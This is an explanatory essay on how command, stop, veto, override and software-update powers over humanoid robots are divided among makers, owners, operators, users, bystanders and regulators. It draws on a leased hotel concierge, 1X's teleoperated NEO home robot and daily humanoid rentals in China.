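# Who controls robots in use: dividing command, veto and override among owners, operators, users and the public

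## The parties to a robot and the powers each can hold

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and can work in places built for people. Hotels have begun to put them in their lobbies. YYForce (2026), a workforce and robotics company, announced in November that a humanoid concierge called Six Seven would answer guests' questions about menus, events and transport at the Novotel Singapore on Stevens. A Shangri-La hotel at Shanghai's Hongqiao Airport already has a humanoid on its front desk, according to New Atlas' *World's first hotel entirely staffed by robots to open in 2027* (2026).

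When a hotel leases a two-legged robot of this kind, six parties can affect what the robot does. The *maker* builds the machine and supplies its software. The *owner* holds legal title, and here is the leasing company. The *operator* runs the robot in service, on site or remotely, and here is a technician whom the leasing company sends or keeps on call. The *user* is whoever the robot works for, in this case the hotel. A *bystander* is a person near the robot who has no contract concerning it, such as a guest crossing the lobby, whose contract is for a room. A *public authority*, such as a safety regulator or the police, has whatever powers the law provides.

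These are roles, and one company can fill several of them. YYForce develops humanoids and also deploys, leases and maintains service robots. The maker may also be several companies. An article on Mondaq about injuries from home robots lists who might be liable: the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the AI model, the integrator who put the parts together, and the owner who gave an unclear spoken order.

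*Command power* is the power to tell the robot what to do, as when the hotel tells it to carry a suitcase to the lift. A *veto* blocks an action before it starts, as when a receptionist sees that the suitcase belongs to somebody else and cancels the errand before the robot sets off. A *stop right* is the power to halt the robot once it is moving, for example if a child runs in front of it. An *override* replaces the robot's decision, or another party's command, with one's own. The technician overrides the robot by using a joystick to walk it back to the desk. *Update power* is the power to change the software, which affects how the robot handles every later suitcase.

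Stop, veto and override powers take different amounts of knowledge to use well. A person pressing stop only needs to see that something is wrong. A person with a veto has to know the plan in advance, and the robot has to wait for an answer, which delays even harmless errands. A person overriding the robot needs a better plan and a way to carry it out, and two people with this power may send the robot in opposite directions, a conflict that doesn't arise when both press stop. This suggests that the right to stop a robot is the easiest power to give to many people, although someone could misuse it to keep the robot from doing any work.

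The table below shows the powers each party has over the leased hotel robot. The entries are for an ordinary lease, and a different contract could change several of them.

| Party | Command power | Stop right | Veto | Override | Update power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Indirect, through the model it trains | Only with a remote connection | Yes, through limits in the software | Only with a remote connection | Yes |
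| Owner (leasing company) | None day to day | Through the operator | Yes, through the lease's terms of use | Through the operator | May accept or delay updates, if the maker allows it |
| Operator (technician) | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the robot asks for approval | Yes, by joystick or remote control | Installs updates but does not write them |
| User (hotel) | Yes: sets tasks, hours and places | Yes, by button or app | Yes, over its own robot's tasks | Over guests' requests | Small: menus, events, local information |
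| Bystander (guest) | Spoken requests, within the hotel's limits | Only with a button in reach | None | None | None |
| Public authority | None | By order to the hotel or owner | By ban, licence or standard | None, unless a law grants it | Can require changes by law |

The table shows that bystanders have almost no powers over the robot, although it may fall on them. The maker can remotely change the robot's behaviour in this lobby and every other lobby at once. Robots that take commands or updates from one source form a *fleet*, and hotels may soon contain fleets. Pudu Robotics, a Shenzhen company, plans a hotel for 2027 in which, New Atlas reports, the reception, delivery and cleaning robots will all use one shared AI model.

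Public authorities mostly act before a robot is put into use. On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry said it would seek comment on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids (Global Times, *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026). The proposal would define the duties of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Every robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is on, and users could switch off its emotional mode with one touch. The switch-off rule would give users a power that the maker has to build in. Two days earlier, other Chinese authorities had announced that certain legged robots would need export licences from 29 December, which amounts to a veto over where the robots can go.

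Which of these powers should more people hold, and which are safer with a single party? If more people should hold a power, should it go to owners, the people who use or work beside the robots, bystanders, or the public as a whole?

### Why a two-legged robot is hard to stop

Most machines are safe once they have no power. An industrial arm on a fixed base, for example, brakes and stays where it is. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 13850, sets the general rules for emergency stops. A single human action must start the stop. The function must always be available and take priority over all other functions, without impairing protective ones such as the release of trapped people. The machine then stays stopped until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart it. A category 0 stop removes power at once, while a category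 1 stop slows the machine under power, then removes the power. One button normally covers the whole machine, but it can also cover part of a machine or a group of machines.

A stop must also create no additional hazards, and its design must let people press the button without having to consider the effects. A factory can therefore sensibly give anyone a stop right by putting a red button within reach, since pressing it takes no training and cannot make matters worse.

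This arrangement doesn't work for a walking humanoid, which falls without power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". A machine's *safe state* is the condition it goes to when stopped, chosen so that stopping does no harm. The fixed arm's safe state is having no power, but a biped's is standing still in balance, which requires working motors, sensors and software. A fault in any of these can make the robot fall during or after the stop. Braking too hard can also topple it. If the order to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to place that foot before it can stop.

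Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a test cell of 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, a humanoid from one of the two largest Chinese makers. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop order by radio. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, and the controller and radio link added some tens of milliseconds. The robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The researchers put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but their sum appears to use the usual radio delay of at most 39 milliseconds. With the 192 milliseconds that the link's watchdog timer permits, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. The standard rule for placing light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, at which a person covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds. Few lobbies have room for a guarded gap of that size around a robot concierge, and the robot may also be walking towards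 the person.

The team also cut the robot's connection in four ways, three times each. In all twelve trials the G1 reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. In the certified machinery the researchers used for comparison, a Siemens reference system, the switches that cut the power have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the G1's balancing software, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete robot is certified.

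*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate how likely an emergency stop is to succeed from a robot's current state. The stop starts a fallback controller, which tries to bring the robot to a "minimum risk condition", standing with both feet on the ground and arms raised alongside the body. V(x) is the probability that the controller gets the robot from state x to this condition within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. The robot is stoppable in state x if V(x) ≥ α, where α is a threshold the designer picks. Because nobody can calculate V exactly for so complex a body, the researchers train a neural network to estimate it from simulated stops. The network can also trigger a stop itself when its estimate drops below α. The method assumes a known task and environment, which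 limits its use in a lobby full of luggage and children.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) describe a stop controller for the G1 that receives the robot's tilt, rotation and joint readings but no information about its task. Alongside the controller, the system estimates the probability that a stop will succeed and how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over the last several readings. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors only resist movement and the robot goes down. In simulation, 96.4% of 179,650 stops succeeded when started from poses in recordings of human movement, and the limit was around 2 to 3 metres per second. In a harder test, the researchers triggered stops near the riskiest moment of 59 simulated clips of walking, dancing, fighting and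 running, ten times per clip. Forty-five clips produced no failures, while five failed at least seven times out of ten.

A concierge moves slowly, so it should stay upright in most stops, but one failure in 28 is still a lot for a button that anyone may press without thinking. With these systems, a guest who presses the button requests a stop, and software determines whether the robot stands or falls, so whoever trains that software helps determine how every stop ends. This is relevant to the Singapore lobby because the headline of HeadTopics' *ホテルにヒューマノイドのコンシェルジュを導入へ YYForceがUnitree G1とNVIDIAの技術を活用* names the G1 as the basis for the hotel's concierge.

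ISO is still drafting *Robotics* (ISO 25785-1), a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced. By June 2026 it had reached stage 30.20, at which the committee begins consultation on a draft. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that the project was approved in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and should lead to publication around May 2028. The standard will not cover the hotel robot. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control. For other settings, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots.

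A hotel could avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a robot with wheels. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the full sense of "humanoid" for robots with two legs and dexterous hands, but includes wheeled machines with a torso and arms as a variant. A robot on a stable wheeled base stays upright without power, so its stop button can work in the ordinary way. It cannot climb stairs, but in a lobby that may be an acceptable trade-off.

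### How commands reach the robot, and what a bystander can see

An *on-board model* runs on a computer inside the robot. It interprets what the robot's cameras and microphones pick up and chooses a response without waiting for a network. YYForce's concierge works this way, on an NVIDIA Jetson computer. A *cloud model* does the same work in a distant data centre, so the robot depends on its connection and on the company running the service. People in the lobby can't tell by looking which kind of model a robot uses.

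*Teleoperation* means moving a robot directly from a distance. The person doing this may be in plain view. Dong-Ilbo's *China’s humanoid robot rentals shift from novelty to service* (2026) describes a rented humanoid that came with a technician to explain it and that customers could drive with a joystick or a phone app. A bystander may notice a joystick, but can't tell someone steering by phone from anyone else using one. The driver can also be far away, as with 1X's home robot NEO, whose remote operators can see into the buyer's home.

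In *remote assistance*, a person answers the robot's questions or approves its plans without moving it directly. The hotel robot might send a picture of a blocked corridor and ask which way to go. The guest sees only a pause. *Software updates* are even harder to notice, since they can arrive overnight and change what the robot does the next morning. A maker may also keep a remote connection that the hotel does not know about.

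People misjudge who is controlling a robot. At a lantern festival in Taishan, in southern China, a Unitree H1 walked up to the crowd barrier and seemed to lunge at an elderly woman. Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska of Edinburgh Napier University, writing in Asia Times, criticised the media for blaming AI and pointed out that the user controls an H1 with a handheld joystick. Liu and colleagues note that a human-like body and movement lead people to credit the machine with intentions of its own. A bystander who wants the robot to stop may therefore plead with it instead of with the person holding the joystick, who could be ten metres away.

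The route also affects whether a stop works. Strathearn and Sobolewska report that the emergency cut-offs for a low battery or overheating on Unitree's four-legged Go2 are normally automatic, but in one mode a remote operator has to trigger them. A right to stop the robot that depends on someone else's attention is less useful than a button on the robot's back.

### How many humanoids are in use

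Counts for 2026 agree that humanoid robot numbers are growing fast, but the totals differ widely. Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half: Counterpoint's 22,000, a rival firm's 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. China's industry ministry gives more than 40,000 for the same six months, but that figure counts robots produced, which may not reach customers until much later.

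Figures for robots in use are scarcer. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* provides one, and adding the 38,000 shipments since then gives roughly 54,000 machines, some of which will be in storage or out of order. Many are never used around the public. According to Counterpoint, 33.6% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance, 27% to research and producing training data, 19% to service and guidance, which would include a hotel concierge, and 12.8% to manufacturing. Deployments in shops, theme parks and other public places then accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, so the share of humanoids with bystanders around them is probably rising.

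Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH, accounted for about 75% of humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter, based on the market shares in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). AgiBot and Unitree alone had almost the same share in the first half. Thousands of hotels, parks, shops and laboratories already hold command power over these robots, but only a handful of firms hold update power, wherever the makers keep it.

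## A home robot on subscription: 1X's NEO

The Californian company 1X makes NEO, a two-legged robot for private homes, and keeps more control over it than the power to update its software. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and wears a knitted suit over a soft body. When a chore is too hard for it, a 1X employee can put on a virtual-reality headset and do the chore through the robot. The employee can see the home but, unlike the technicians who accompany some rented humanoids in China, cannot be seen by the people in it.

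When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, customers could buy the robot for 20,000 dollars, with priority delivery in 2026, or rent it for 499 dollars a month and wait longer, according to *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). The purchase price includes a three-year warranty, and buyers need no subscription, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Renters commit to at least six months, as Joanna Stern wrote in a Wall Street Journal review quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* makes clear that the rent does not go toward buying the robot, so subscribers must still return it even after 41 months, when they will have paid more than the purchase price.

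1X had probably not delivered a NEO to any paying customer by early November 2026, as there seems to be no public confirmation of a delivery. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at its factory in Hayward, California, but the first robots were going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing. The company also said it had sold out its first year's capacity, more than 10,000 robots, within five days. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* points out that these were reservations with a refundable deposit of 200 dollars. It reports that employees got the first robots to try at home, some American customers could expect theirs before the end of the year, and other countries would follow from 2027. The safeguards described below are therefore still promises. Journalists have seen them only in part, and nobody knows yet how they work in customers' homes.

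It is also uncertain how much remote help a NEO will need. Jang and colleagues promise that it will open doors, fetch items and turn off the lights at night from the first day. Any task that takes longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. When Stern tested NEO in 2025, a person controlled it throughout. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold a shirt, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and CEO, said at the time that NEO would do most things in the home by itself when it shipped. In a 2026 podcast interview, reported in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, he conceded that customers who want everything to work from day one will need some teleoperation, and predicted that it will never disappear.

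### A remote session, step by step

Suppose a family wants NEO to load the dishwasher, which it has not learned to do. The owner uses the app to book a session with a "1X Expert", a company employee working in the United States. At the start of the session, the owner gives the Expert access with a spoken command or on their phone. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be then change colour, to blue according to BGR. The Expert sees the kitchen through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height and hears it through the microphones. Software blurs any people in the picture, and NEO stays out of rooms the owner has marked as closed. The owner can end the session at any time. Afterwards, 1X can use the robot's recordings to train its AI model unless the owner has opted out.

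1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, says the Expert's job is to "guide" NEO or "remotely supervise its actions". Stern saw teleoperation, although that description sounds like remote assistance. According to the same page, owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, using the app and their own headset.

An owner can check some of these safeguards but has to trust 1X on others. The easiest to test is the ban on entering closed rooms. An owner can mark the bedroom as closed, send NEO down the hall and see whether it goes in. NEO can still look through an open bedroom door from the hall, though. Closing a bathroom to NEO also means that NEO won't clean it.

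The owner controls booking and admission, so they know which sessions should take place, but they can't verify that 1X is unable to connect at other times. The coloured light is meant to reveal such connections, and it is the only one of these signals that a guest can see. But if software controls the light, a software change or an intruder could stop it from changing when someone connects. The light is also no use when nobody is home, and doing chores in an empty house is one of NEO's selling points. A suspicious owner could monitor how much data NEO sends over the home's Wi-Fi, but this wouldn't be conclusive. NEO also has a 5G connection that bypasses the household's router, and it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers even when working alone.

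Owners have to rely almost entirely on 1X's word that people are blurred in the video the Expert sees. The app lets owners look through NEO's cameras but does not show them the Expert's view. SMARTmania notes that even perfect blurring of people would leave letters on the kitchen table readable.

The right to end a session is a stop right, and owners can test it, preferably when the robot is holding nothing. SlashGear reports that a teleoperated Tesla robot collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected. NEO is light and soft, so its fall would probably do less harm than a heavier humanoid's, but it can carry 25 kilograms. If an owner ends a session while NEO is holding a stack of plates, the owner is relying on its balancing software to keep it from falling or dropping them.

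### Who holds which power

1X makes NEO and operates it during remote sessions. Under a subscription, 1X presumably also owns the robot, since the subscriber pays only to use it and must return it. The table below therefore separates buyers from subscribers. Several entries are inferred from 1X's product descriptions, and the final contract might differ.

| Party | Command power | Stop right | Veto | Override | Update power |
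|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X as maker | Indirect, through the model it trains | Unclear | Yes: it blocks cooking at first | Only in sessions the customer admits, by its own promise | Yes |
| 1X Expert (operator) | Yes, during a session | Yes, during a session | Presumably, by declining a task | Yes, by teleoperation | Indirect: sessions can become training data |
| Buyer (owner and user) | Yes, by voice, app or headset | Yes, in the app | Over sessions and rooms | Yes, by steering NEO | Can withhold training data; right to refuse updates unclear |
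| Subscriber (user only) | As the buyer, until the subscription ends | As the buyer | As the buyer | As the buyer | As the buyer |
| Partner, child, guest or cleaner (not the customer) | Perhaps, by spoken request | Unclear without the customer's phone | None that 1X promises | None | None |
| Public authority | None | By order to 1X or the customer | By ban or privacy law | None, unless a law grants it | Can require changes by law |

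A NEO customer has more day-to-day power than the hotel with its leased robot, because the customer can personally take over the machine. 1X also has more power than an ordinary manufacturer, because it employs both the people who write NEO's software and the operators who steer the robot. The hotel's technician, by contrast, may work for a leasing company that would notice, and perhaps object, if the manufacturer did something odd.

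### What the contract leaves open

A contract could settle the unclear entries. Customers accept 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) when they pay the deposit. The terms limit NEO to personal, domestic use and prohibit customers from reselling it. A subscription may require a minimum number of months. 1X may change the price until it accepts the order, and may cancel a pre-order for any reason if it refunds the deposit. The terms do not cover what happens when a subscription ends, whether a customer may refuse a software update, or when 1X may suspend a robot.

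The answers may be in the Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at purchase, or in its privacy policy. But customers can wait on the list for a year without having seen the sale contract. Once 1X invites them to order, they have 14 days to back out before they lose their deposit. The deposit is only 200 dollars, but by then some will have planned around the robot's arrival, for example to help an elderly parent.

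Subscribers can extend at the end of the term, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, and TechRadar describes a customer who pays until returning the robot. Neither article explains what happens to what NEO has remembered about the household. Who should control updates is a harder question, because refusing one might leave a known fault in the robot, while accepting one might remove a skill that the customer relies on. A buyer who has paid 20,000 dollars would reasonably expect a say.

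Suspension would affect buyers as well as subscribers. NEO's main computer is on board, so a robot that 1X had cut off might still open doors, but it would lose its remote sessions and perhaps any task that needs the company's servers. A buyer owns the robot but depends on 1X's service for the harder chores. The pre-order terms also let 1X transfer its rights to another company without asking. If the sale contract has a similar clause, the household could end up with an operator it did not choose.

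Robot rental contracts can be more explicit. RobotLAB, an American company that installs robots, publishes its terms. Subscriptions renew automatically, customers who leave early pay a three-month penalty, and late payment may lead to suspension. These terms favour the company, but customers can read them in advance. In the European Union, renters would also have rights that do not depend on the contract.

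### What makes people feel in control

A household could have many formal powers over a robot and still feel that somebody else was running it. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, studied this feeling at the University of Washington. They surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34, of whom 18 were women and nearly all had some college education. Participants watched a video of Stretch, a household robot from the company Hello Robot, and read descriptions of four versions of it:

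- a fully autonomous robot that runs the manufacturer's program and may start chores without being told;
- a user-programmed robot that learns from the user's demonstrations and then works alone;
- a teleoperated robot that a professional from outside the household steers;
- a user-controlled robot that the user steers, from home or elsewhere.

For each version, participants rated six aspects of their sense of agency from 1 to 5, including control, predictability and responsibility. The researchers averaged the six ratings and fitted a statistical model:

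rating = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT + 1.250R

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if a person steers it. T is 1 if a third party (the manufacturer or an outside operator) programs or steers the robot. R is 1 if the participant expressed trust in that third party. The AT term is positive because the losses from autonomy and third-party control partly overlap, so the two together lower the rating by less than their sum.

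The predicted sense-of-agency rating was about 3.4 for the user-controlled robot, 2.5 for the user-programmed one, 1.5 for the fully autonomous one and 1.4 for the teleoperated one, with no significant difference between the last two. Involving a third party thus reduced participants' sense of agency more than twice as much as having the robot act by itself. Yang and colleagues conclude that users can keep much of the feeling of control over an autonomous robot by programming it themselves. One participant liked being able to teach, test and correct the robot from a distance. Among participants who trusted the outside operator, the teleoperated robot's rating rose to 2.6, about level with the user-programmed one.

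NEO ordinarily works autonomously on 1X's software, and a 1X employee steers it for harder chores. These modes resemble the two lowest-rated versions in the survey. The comparison is a little unfair to 1X, because the survey's outside professional could log in whenever the robot was on, while a 1X Expert is supposed to wait until the owner grants access. The description of the user-programmed robot also said that a dissatisfied user could take over with a controller. NEO's owners have this override too, and it may partly explain that robot's good rating.

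The participants' preferences changed with the task. The researchers analysed six household scenarios after dropping two that confused people. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred the fully autonomous or the user-programmed robot. For feeding a dog or playing board games with an ill mother while away, they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. As the next best choice, 43% preferred the user-programmed robot to the outside operator, including everyone who had expressed distrust of outsiders. Others wanted a human involved, and one compared the operator to a pet sitter. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, participants overwhelmingly ranked the user-controlled robot first and the fully autonomous one last.

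The study was small, and its young, educated participants were imagining robots, not living with them. A real owner might tire of steering a robot through every snack, and some participants doubted they could do it well. Still, the finding about third parties is large enough to take seriously. A San Francisco startup, Nori Robotics, is trying the user-programmed approach with the A3, a wheeled robot with two arms that costs 1,688 dollars. Owners train it by writing code or through a desktop simulation, and can share the resulting skills, according to New Atlas' *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*. This gives owners some of the update power that 1X keeps, but only if they are willing to learn how to use it.

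### Data in exchange for help

1X argues that NEO can't become useful without remote sessions. Homes are cluttered and varied, so a robot trained only in a laboratory will struggle in most of them. When NEO fails at a task and a person takes over, the recording shows how to do that task. Børnich said on a podcast cited by Xataka that such corrections are 1X's most valuable training data. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that, in the Wall Street Journal interview, he called this exchange a "social contract" that anyone buying NEO in 2026 accepts. Customers can choose how much data to share, and the more they share, the more useful the robot will be.

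In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) goes further and proposes that 1X sell remote operation as its main product. Crowe doubts that humanoids will do laundry by themselves any time soon, but thinks a remotely operated cleaner would be useful now. Under this proposal, 1X would have to be open about when a person is in control, build in strong privacy safeguards and protect the operators' anonymity. Anonymity is fair to the workers, but it would prevent a family from knowing who had seen inside their home.

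The lawyer Kathleen McGee objects to NEO on privacy grounds in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). NEO can collect live video of the home, its layout and the people in it, including children. Police can seek stored recordings with a warrant, and intruders can try to steal them. Even if the recordings are later deleted, it is almost impossible to remove one family's data from a model already trained on it.

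1X replies that it neither sells the data nor builds profiles of its customers, and that customers can opt out of training at any time. According to SMARTmania, the company promises that the robot will still work for those who do. This is a real concession, but it covers only how recordings are used afterwards. During a session the Expert has to see the room to work in it, so a family that doesn't want to be watched has to do without the Expert, and for now without most of the difficult chores. The opt-out also does little harm to 1X only while few people use it. If most customers opted out, the company would lose the data it says it needs.

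How much 1X needs data from homes is debatable. In January 2026 it presented a model that generates a short video of a task and converts the video into movements. The model learned largely from internet videos, and according to 1X it can handle objects and tasks that nobody has demonstrated to it. If this works well, the company will need fewer recordings from homes. So far the model takes about 12 seconds to plan 5 seconds of movement and has trouble pouring, which supports Børnich's view that the robots still need practice in real homes.

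Defenders of remote sessions also point out that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the driverless car company Cruise and now develops home robots, has made a similar comparison with Airbnb and Uber, which became popular despite privacy worries. But a plumber does not normally film the visit and leaves when the work is done, while the robot stays, with its cameras and network connection. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of people who had agreed to the data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela, hired to label the pictures, shared some of them in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. 1X may be safer because its Experts are its own employees in the United States, but the contracts in the Roomba case already forbade the sharing and did not prevent it.

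TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers what they thought of a home robot that learns from household data. Of the 870 who answered, 47% were unsure about the data but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 39% called it an awful breach of privacy. The other 14% picked one of the two answers that expressed no reservations. Because respondents chose to take part, the poll can't show what the public thinks, but it suggests that many would want the help on different terms.

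### The people who did not order the robot

In each of these arguments, the customer is the person who consents. The pre-order terms define "you" as the person who places the order. A partner, a child, a weekend guest or a cleaner may spend as much time in front of NEO's cameras as the customer without having agreed to anything. Yang and colleagues' survey has the same gap, because participants imagined sending a robot to play board games with their mother, but nobody answered as the mother.

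The owner books a session and lets the Expert in, and 1X's descriptions give other people in the home no veto. If NEO accepts voice commands from anyone, a six-year-old could admit an operator, but if it obeys only the account holder, a partner who is undressed may be unable to keep the operator out. If the blurring works, it protects these people without their having to ask, and the light warns them if they know what blue means. A cleaner can refuse to work in the house, but may lose the job by doing so.

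Safety has a similar gap. 1X advises users to remain attentive while NEO is working, especially around children, vulnerable people or pets, but TechRadar notes that this fits poorly with advertising that shows owners leaving the house. If the customer is out, they can't see everything that is happening at home, even with the app, and a grandmother who is there may not have the app.

The law can protect people who are not customers. TechRadar reports that Sony could not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act because Aibo recognised the faces of family members. However, such a ban also denies the robot to households in which everyone wants one.

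As a more modest step, 1X could let anyone in the room end a remote session with a spoken word, even without an account. Children would sometimes abuse this, but usually that would only leave a chore such as loading the dishwasher unfinished, as long as NEO can stop without falling. Giving every member of the household a veto over remote sessions would be more disruptive, because one teenager could then keep the robot from ever getting help. Families could reasonably leave bookings to the customer if the app also notified everyone else in the home when the next session was due.

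## Humanoids rented by the day in China

Most people who rent a humanoid in China want it for a day or an evening, whereas 1X's customers will live with one robot for months or years. The person steering the rented robot usually stands a few metres away.

AgiBot, one of the three makers that dominate the market, opened a rental platform with the robotics company Flycode on 22 December 2025. The platform is called Qingtian Rent in Chinese and has also used the names Botshare and, mostly abroad, Sharebot. Customers order through the messaging app WeChat for weddings, trade shows, concerts and more than a dozen other uses. Zhang (2025) reported in *China’s AgiBot Launches Robot Leasing Platform With Daily Rates Up to USD14,227* that the platform started with 50 cities, over 600 service providers and over 1,000 robots. By April 2026 it could send out more than 4,000 robots in over 100 cities,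 according to 聯合新聞網's *陸機器人租賃首度出海*. In November it had 20 regional operation centres, which had staged nearly 200 robot shows over the National Day holiday, according to Gasgoo's *SHAREBOT Establishes 20 Operation Centers Nationwide* (2026).

The number of orders the platform gets is less certain. An AgiBot executive said early in 2026 that orders had settled at over 200 a day, according to People's Daily Online's *Short-term rental boom puts humanoid robots to work on short gigs*. PYMNTS's *Consumers Won’t Buy Robots. They’ll Rent Them* (2026), citing CNN, reports 5,500 orders in three months, or about 60 a day. Both figures can be right only if orders dropped sharply after the first weeks or the company counted them differently.

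Rents have fallen sharply. The platform's package for company parties started at 13,300 yuan a day in December 2025 and at 3,899 yuan, under 600 dollars, in October 2026, as 冀 (2026) reported in *从每天一万三，降到每天三千九！”人形机器人行业迎来商业化大考*. A Unitree G1 with an operator cost 6,000 to 8,000 yuan a day in the second half of 2025 and now costs about 3,000. Makers have built more robots, and thousands of new firms are competing to rent them out. In April 2026, China had about 153,000 companies connected in some way to robot rental. Most of them can't be renting out humanoids, because there are almost three times as many of these companies as humanoids installed worldwide.

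The research firm iiMedia expects the Chinese market to grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026, according to 姚 (2026), in *有公司一年七轮融资，机器人租赁火了！资本正从投硬件转向重服务*. The platform's chairman was already using the same forecast in December 2025. If all rents had fallen as far as the party package, a tenfold rise in revenue would require more than thirty times as many rentals. Investors still seem to believe in the business, since Qingtian Rent closed its seventh funding round of the year in November.

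The company says entertainment makes up only 27% of its orders, marketing 25%, service work 24%, tourism and education 14%, and light industry 10%. iiMedia's chief executive, Zhang Yi, thinks demand is still concentrated in shows and exhibitions and comes mostly from customers who want to try something new. On either account, most rented humanoids perform or work in front of people who did not hire them.

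### The engineer who comes with the robot

*这个春节，机器人疯狂打工* (王, 2026) describes how a well-run rental works. The customer signs a contract that sets the rent, the hours, a deposit (usually half the rent) and who pays for damage to the robot. An operator brings the robot to the site, tests it, and stays for the whole event to control it and deal with emergencies. Afterwards the two sides inspect the robot together and sign, and the operator takes it away.

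A rented humanoid typically comes with one engineer, according to People's Daily Online. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地人形機器人租賃市場量增價跌，平台訂單排到3月* (2026) reports that a firm in Ningbo charged about 8,000 yuan a day for two robots, with two operators and roughly a minute of dancing.

The renter chooses the task, usually from a menu of prepared routines, and the engineer turns that choice into commands. A shop manager who wants the robot to stop tells the engineer. A passer-by can do the same, which is an advantage over NEO, because nobody in the room can see NEO's remote operator. However, the engineer has no duty to obey a stranger and may hesitate to interrupt a show that a customer has paid for.

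The renter may not know whom the engineer works for. Brokers pass some orders along several times and take 30 to 50% in commission. In one case described by 王, a client paid 12,000 yuan for a shopping centre's opening and the firm that did the work received 7,000. The division is more orderly at Qingtian Rent, where the platform assigns orders, collects payment and sets service standards while local partners carry out the jobs, according to 鍾 in *〈走進中國〉日租金自3萬降至3,000元 機器人租賃量增價跌*.

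This table covers an ordinary rental that includes an engineer. Several entries for the maker and the platform are inferences from how companies describe the service.

| Party | Command power | Stop right | Veto | Override | Update power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker (AgiBot, Unitree or another) | Indirect, through the model and built-in movements | Only with a remote connection | Through limits in the software | Only with a remote connection | Yes |
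| Platform (Qingtian Rent) | Assigns the job, not the movements | Through the engineer | Can refuse an order or an uninsured robot | Through the engineer | Supplies routines |
| Owner (platform or rental firm) | Through the engineer | Through the engineer | Can refuse an unsuitable site | Through the engineer | May add its own routines |
| Engineer (operator) | Yes | Yes, if the robot can break off in time | Yes, by not starting a routine | Yes | Loads routines |
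| Renter (user) | Chooses the task, time and place | By telling the engineer | By cancelling a task | None directly | None |
| Guest or passer-by (bystander) | None beyond conversation | Only by appealing to the engineer | None | None | None |
| Public authority | None | By order to the venue or rental firm | By ban, licence or standard | None, unless a law grants it | Can require changes by law |

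Makers keep control of the robots' basic software but let rental firms make limited updates. One firm that 王 interviewed has its own developers, who have written dances to more than 20 songs for its rental robots. This makes the robots more useful, but the software behind a kick or a spin may come from a company the renter has never heard of.

### Renting without the engineer

Sending an engineer with each robot is expensive. In Chengdu, a robot operator earned over 800 yuan a day in early 2026, at least twice as much as other event staff. At October's daily rent of about 3,000 yuan for a G1, that wage would take more than a quarter of the rental firm's income before transport and repairs. Customers also increasingly want ten or twenty robots to dance together, which becomes costly if each robot needs its own operator.

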